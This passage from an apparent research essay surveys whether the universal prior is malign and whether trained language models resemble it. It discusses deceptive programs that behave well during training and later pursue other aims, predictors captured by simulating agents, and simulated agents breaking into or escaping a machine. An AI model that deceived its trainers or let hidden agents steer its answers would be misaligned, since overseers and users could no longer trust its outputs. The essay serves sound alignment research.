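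They then disagreed about whether the loss bound excludes programs with goals. Suppose the bound allows 5,000 bits of loss, and a program predicts perfectly except for one deliberate error that adds 20 bits. The program stays far within the bound no matter when it makes the error, because the bound limits only total loss. This example supports the objector, who was confident enough to offer perhaps $400 for a post showing that such bounds rule these programs out.

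A cut-off on running time describes a neural network better than the speed prior does. Training adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network, which takes the same time to run whatever their values. Solutions that need more time are unavailable, and faster solutions have no advantage.

### A fast program with a search inside it

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Conditioning Predictive Models*, had earlier considered whether a strict limit on computation would exclude deceptive programs, which behave well during training so that training selects them and then pursue other aims. A deceptive program needs extra computation to work out whether training is over, so the limit seems to favour honest programs.

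Hubinger measured computation by the number of logic gates in a circuit and considered tasks such as "classify this image, given these labelled examples". A circuit could store a ready-made solution for each task. If a stored solution takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 tasks. The smallest circuit then searches for a solution to each task and runs what it finds. But the search itself need not select fast solutions. If it selects simple ones, and the simplest solution to one task is deceptive, the smallest circuit behaves deceptively on that task.

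One commenter noticed that the proof uses no fact about deception, so it would work for any other property. The conclusion therefore depends on the premise that such a search sometimes picks a deceptive solution. Another commenter asked why the fastest circuit would search at all when it could contain good rules for each task. Hubinger warned that the example does not directly apply to real machine learning.

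*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* presents both sides of the argument. A sharp speed penalty might eliminate the extra work a deceptive model has to do to keep track of its trainers' intended goal as well as its own, but Hubinger's circuits are a rebuttal to this. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* is more hopeful and does not fully accept Hubinger's proof. It adds that in practice a speed penalty always acts alongside a preference for simplicity, because training a neural network already favours simple solutions.

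If Hubinger is right, a bounded model can still contain a program with goals. But that program would get its goals from a search inside the model, and could try to mislead people without considering other universes. If such a program existed, limiting computation would not be enough for safety, but we would still know little about whether the model resembles a universal prior.

### Steiner's case that little follows in practice

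In *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal* (2022), Charlie Steiner initially thought the universal prior was probably harmless, but concluded that it is malign after counting bits. Steiner estimates that our universe and the agents' universe take similar numbers of bits to specify, as do the two read-out rules, and that most of the difference comes from singling out one person. The direct world program has to pick that person from everyone of the same kind in every quantum branch, whereas the agents need to pick only from the people who use the prior.

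The outcome therefore depends on how many people use the exact prior. If only one person in the universe ever consults it, the agents need almost no bits to find that person, and they control the forecast. If everyone of that kind consults it, both programs need the same number of bits to pick one person out, and the forecast is probably safe. The most vulnerable person is the first to find a machine that computes the exact prior and use it for a crucial decision.

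Steiner then argues that none of this matters for AI safety, because nobody has such a machine and practical substitutes, such as cut-off induction or a randomly initialised network of fixed size, are unaffected by things they cannot simulate. Reasoning about the agents in the abstract doesn't help much, because agents from a simple universe may still have complicated desires, as humans do. Even someone who knew those desires would find it hard to work out which bits of output would serve them.

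There may be exceptions. In one of Steiner's examples, someone builds a bomb that would destroy our universe and wires it to explode if the prior's next bit is a one, so most agents would presumably prefer a zero. Page 301 is a harder case because the agents' preferred page depends on what some reader will do with it.

A commenter on *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* defends studying ideal cases by pointing to computer science, where an algorithm's worst-case running time often predicts how long real programs take. When it misleads, the commenter says, the analysis has left out some factor. Running time is one factor that the universal prior leaves out but that matters for a trained network, and it is hard to see how the argument could work in its original form once running time is included. This leaves the version in which a model reasons about simulators, as Kosoy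 expects a capable predictor to do.

### Fixed cameras and general inductors

Whether a model would reason in this way depends on what it is trying to predict. Hubinger and colleagues describe a language model's training data as the output of a "camera", which for text is the whole procedure that turns the world into data. People and machines put text on the internet, and a company copies some of it, filters it and divides it into tokens. The model gets information about the world only through this procedure.

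Hubinger and colleagues then distinguish two kinds of predictor. The first has a fixed, physical model of its camera, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". The details may be uncertain, but its hypotheses include only physical ways of collecting data. The second is a general inductor. Its hypotheses cover many possible sources for its inputs, perhaps every computable one, and it updates their weights by Bayes' rule. It predicts what the likely sources would produce next.

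The general inductor is vulnerable to anthropic capture, in which a predictor assigns high probability to a simulator producing its inputs and so predicts what the simulator would show it. The simulator can then influence the predictor without any contact between them. A predictor with a fixed physical camera gives simulated cameras no weight, so arguments about the number of simulations don't change its forecast. An author prior is similarly protected, but its class is narrower than the camera predictor's, because a camera pointed at the web also records AI systems and faulty software.

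We can't use ordinary training text to tell the two kinds of predictor apart. Suppose a simulator copies the real web exactly until some important moment. The real camera and the simulated one then give every training token the same probability, so the odds between them don't change during training. Even if a model predicted 10^12 tokens of web text superbly, we still wouldn't know which camera it was modeling.

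Hubinger and colleagues suspect that the general inductor is simpler than the fixed one. It can work out the source of its data as it goes, while the fixed version has to contain a description of which cameras count as physical. A deceptive model may not need this description either, since it can choose whichever interpretation of its task would give it the most power. They suggest collecting training data in the simplest way possible, so that the intended camera takes few bits to describe. They doubt that theory can determine how a real model turns its picture of the world into predictions, and expect that researchers will have to look inside the model.

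A model also needs some understanding of its own situation before it can reason about who supplies its training data. Hubinger and colleagues think training on text rewards this understanding only slightly. Jacob Pfau, a commenter, found this hard to reconcile with their worry about anthropic capture, and expected the reward to grow as companies select their training data more carefully. Hubinger agreed that the reward exists. A model that understands its situation can better predict how people select data, what AI companies do and what other AI systems write.

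### Imitating a predictor that is malign

In 2022 Cleo Nardo, a forum writer, described how an ordinary language model could have the same problem without simulating anyone. Alice finds a box with a red button and asks a predictor whether the box makes ice cream. The box would actually release gremlins, Nardo's name for the agents. In some simulated worlds, gremlins send a copy of Alice a box that really does make ice cream. These worlds match everything Alice has observed, so they raise the predictor's probability that her box makes ice cream, and Alice may press the button.

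Nardo calls such a predictor leaky because things inside its simulations affect what happens outside them. In the mildest leak, the gremlins stay inside and only change which worlds fit the evidence. In a worse one, they break into the software that runs the simulation and set the answer to 99%. In the worst, they escape the machine.

Now suppose Alice puts the question to a language model. The model could have learned its task in several ways that fit its training equally well:

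- It estimates in what share of the worlds that fit the evidence Alice's box makes ice cream.
- It estimates what a machine that simulated each of those worlds would conclude about it.
- It estimates the final answer of a machine that simulated all of them.

The first reading is fairly safe. On the other two, the model's answer depends on whether it predicts that gremlins would take over the imagined machine. If it does, its probability for ice cream on the second reading is only slightly too high, because the machine misjudges only the worlds that contain gremlins. On the third reading, it reports 99%. The model can predict the takeover without simulating any universes, because it only needs to have read Christiano's essay and followed the argument. This answers Steiner's point that approximations are unaffected by what they cannot simulate.

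The weak step is the choice among the three readings. A model trained to predict web text has little reason to answer questions about ice cream by modelling a machine that simulates all possible worlds. If a user asks for the output of a Solomonoff predictor, however, a model that has learned from essays about malign priors may well write a malign forecast. But a human author who had read the same essays could write it too, so the author prior would also give that forecast some weight. The behaviour Nardo describes would therefore be poor evidence that a model resembles a universal prior.

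### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to build a network that resembles a universal prior. They generated random programs, ran each for a limited time and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. In theory, a network with enough capacity and unlimited data that reaches the lowest possible loss on this task exactly reproduces the prior defined by these time-limited programs. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers also drew programs from a distribution that yielded 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that changing the distribution in this way keeps the prior universal under mild conditions.

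Grau-Moya and colleagues tested networks of three sizes on sources for which the best possible predictor is known. In these sources, the chance of each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier symbols, up to 24. Larger networks did better on the 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols. The largest Transformer (the design behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time) matched the best possible predictor. Large Transformers trained on the output of random programs also did well on other tasks. Later experiments replicated this kind of transfer and extended it to real data, where networks first trained on random output learned faster and generalised better.

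However, Young and Witbrock (2024) point out in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* that the Transformers were often the best networks on sequences no longer than those in training, but often became the worst on longer ones, possibly because each position had its own label and the networks had not been trained on labels above 256. Whatever the cause, the exact cut-off prior would not suddenly get worse at symbol 257. At one symbol per character, 256 symbols fill about an eighth of one of the writer's pages.

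These experiments could not have produced agents like Christiano's. Xu estimates that a program for an inhabited Game of Life would be 128 bits long, and under the universal prior a given program of that length turns up about once in 3 × 10^38 samples. A trillion samples will probably miss any particular program much longer than 40 bits. The running-time limit would also stop the Game of Life program long before life appeared.

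The same training method can lead a network towards different priors, depending on the data. As Li and Teng set out, if a sampler picks source ν with probability w(ν) and then draws a text from it, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture in which source ν has weight w(ν). Training on the outputs of random programs therefore leads a network towards a prior over programs, with shorter ones favoured because they turn up more often. Training on web text leads it towards a prior over the sources of that text, weighted by how much each one produces.

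Li and Teng also bound the error when people use a model on a different mix of sources from the one it was trained on. If no source becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, the total error is of order log C + Cη, where η is the model's shortfall from the ideal average loss. If η is a thousandth of a bit and some writers are 100 times as common as in training, the first term is about 6.6 and the second is 0.1, so the bound is useful for kinds of author that were underrepresented in training. But for a source with a weight of 2^-111, such as the agents' program in the case most favourable to them, C could be as large as 2^111, which would make the bound too large to be useful.

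Training also constrains a model's forecast for any one page very little. Li and Teng showed that a model can guess at random after a very improbable passage with almost no increase in its average loss, and at one bit per character the writer's 300 pages have a probability of about 2^-600,000. Unless the book is in the training data, the model's forecast for a page of it depends almost entirely on how the model generalises from other texts.

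### Simplicity in networks that have learned nothing

How a network generalises depends partly on which functions it is likely to compute before training. Sterkenburg describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which Mingard and colleagues gave small networks random parameters and recorded which functions they computed. Each function took a string of zeros and ones and returned a zero or a one. Simple functions appeared far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2^-K(f), where K(f) was an estimate of its complexity from Lempel-Ziv compression, a method that shortens text by finding repeated stretches. The result barely changed when the researchers drew the parameters from a different distribution.

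The formula looks like the universal prior's, but the two measures of complexity can differ enormously. A million digits of pi are very simple under the universal prior, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor cannot shorten them because they have no useful repetitions. The visible output of a short program that produces a universe with inhabitants may also compress poorly. The experiment is evidence that a small network is biased towards simple functions, but it gives no sign of a bias towards simple worlds.

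Sterkenburg doubts that calling a network an approximation of Solomonoff induction explains anything. For any predictor that runs on a real computer, however bad, we can build a universal machine that runs it from a very short program, then set the limits on program length and running time so tightly that no other program fits. The predictor then counts as an approximation of the universal prior for that machine. So the label is evidence only if someone has fixed the machine in advance.

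### Whether a model infers an author

In a test by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at naming anonymous reviewers. This shows that the model knows a great deal about how particular people write and can reason backwards from a text to a person, so it does more than track common word sequences. But the result does not distinguish the author prior from a universal prior, which would lead to the same ability, since a direct world program that fits the text has also located its writer.

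Desai and colleagues asked the model who wrote each text, but they did not test whether its prediction of the next word depends on the answer. A model may be able to identify a reviewer when asked and still make little use of this when it continues the review.

Andreas's small network comes closer, because its internal state contained the author's type and setting that state changed what it wrote. But the experimenters chose the author types. Real text does not come divided into authors, and more than one division can fit its statistics. Suppose Hamilton and Madison each write half of all documents. We would get the same distribution if two imaginary writers each wrote half, one writing like Hamilton 90% of the time and like Madison 10%, and the other with these shares reversed. No measurement of the model's predictions could tell us which pair it uses.

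Recent accounts of a model as a mixture of personas, such as those of Marks and colleagues and of Kang and colleagues, have the same difficulty. A persona account may predict a model's behaviour well and still be only one of many ways to divide up its training data. Internal measurements can make one division more convincing than another. They would be stronger evidence if they came from a large model trained on ordinary text, and if changing the model's internal representation of the author changed its predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

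### Applying the test

The table compares what each prior would lead us to expect with what networks have done.

| Behaviour | Universal prior | Author prior | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies a known writer from a short text | Expected | Expected | Often |
| Learns a pattern that no human author would produce | Expected, for a loss of about the program's length | Not expected | Yes, after training on random programs |
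| Predicts well on texts longer than those in training | Expected | Expected | LSTMs did, Transformers often did not |
| Weighs sources by | Program length | How much each author writes | Frequency in the training data, if training is ideal |

The last row gives the best reason to think that a model trained on human text resembles an author prior more than a universal one. Programs that simulate universes contributed nothing to its training data, and the model could not run them. The resemblance is loose because the model's sources include AI systems, program output and spam, and its errors depend on its design. The second row shows that networks can learn to predict things no human author would write, so excluding simulators in theory does not exclude them from a trained model.

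A more direct test would ask a model to continue two versions of a document that differ only in whether an important decision depends on the continuation. If the universal prior is malign and the model resembles it, the continuation that affects the decision should shift towards whatever simulators would want. But it is hard to say in advance which direction that is. Human writers also change what they write when more is at stake, so an author prior would predict a shift too. A model that had read about simulators could also shift its forecast by imitating the people who wrote about them.

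Part of the theory is easier to test on networks trained on random programs. An experimenter could add two programs that print the same 200 symbols and then differ, with one three bits shorter than the other. A network that has learned the prior should favour the shorter program's continuation by 8 to 1. This test would show whether networks weigh programs by length, and whether they keep the odds unchanged while both programs predict equally well. It would not cover the inhabitants, because nobody has found a short program that produces any.

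The debate has so far relied mostly on argument. Abram Demski edits an index of it, *Malign Prior Arguments*, which lists ten posts from 2018 onwards. Judging by their titles, none reports an experiment.
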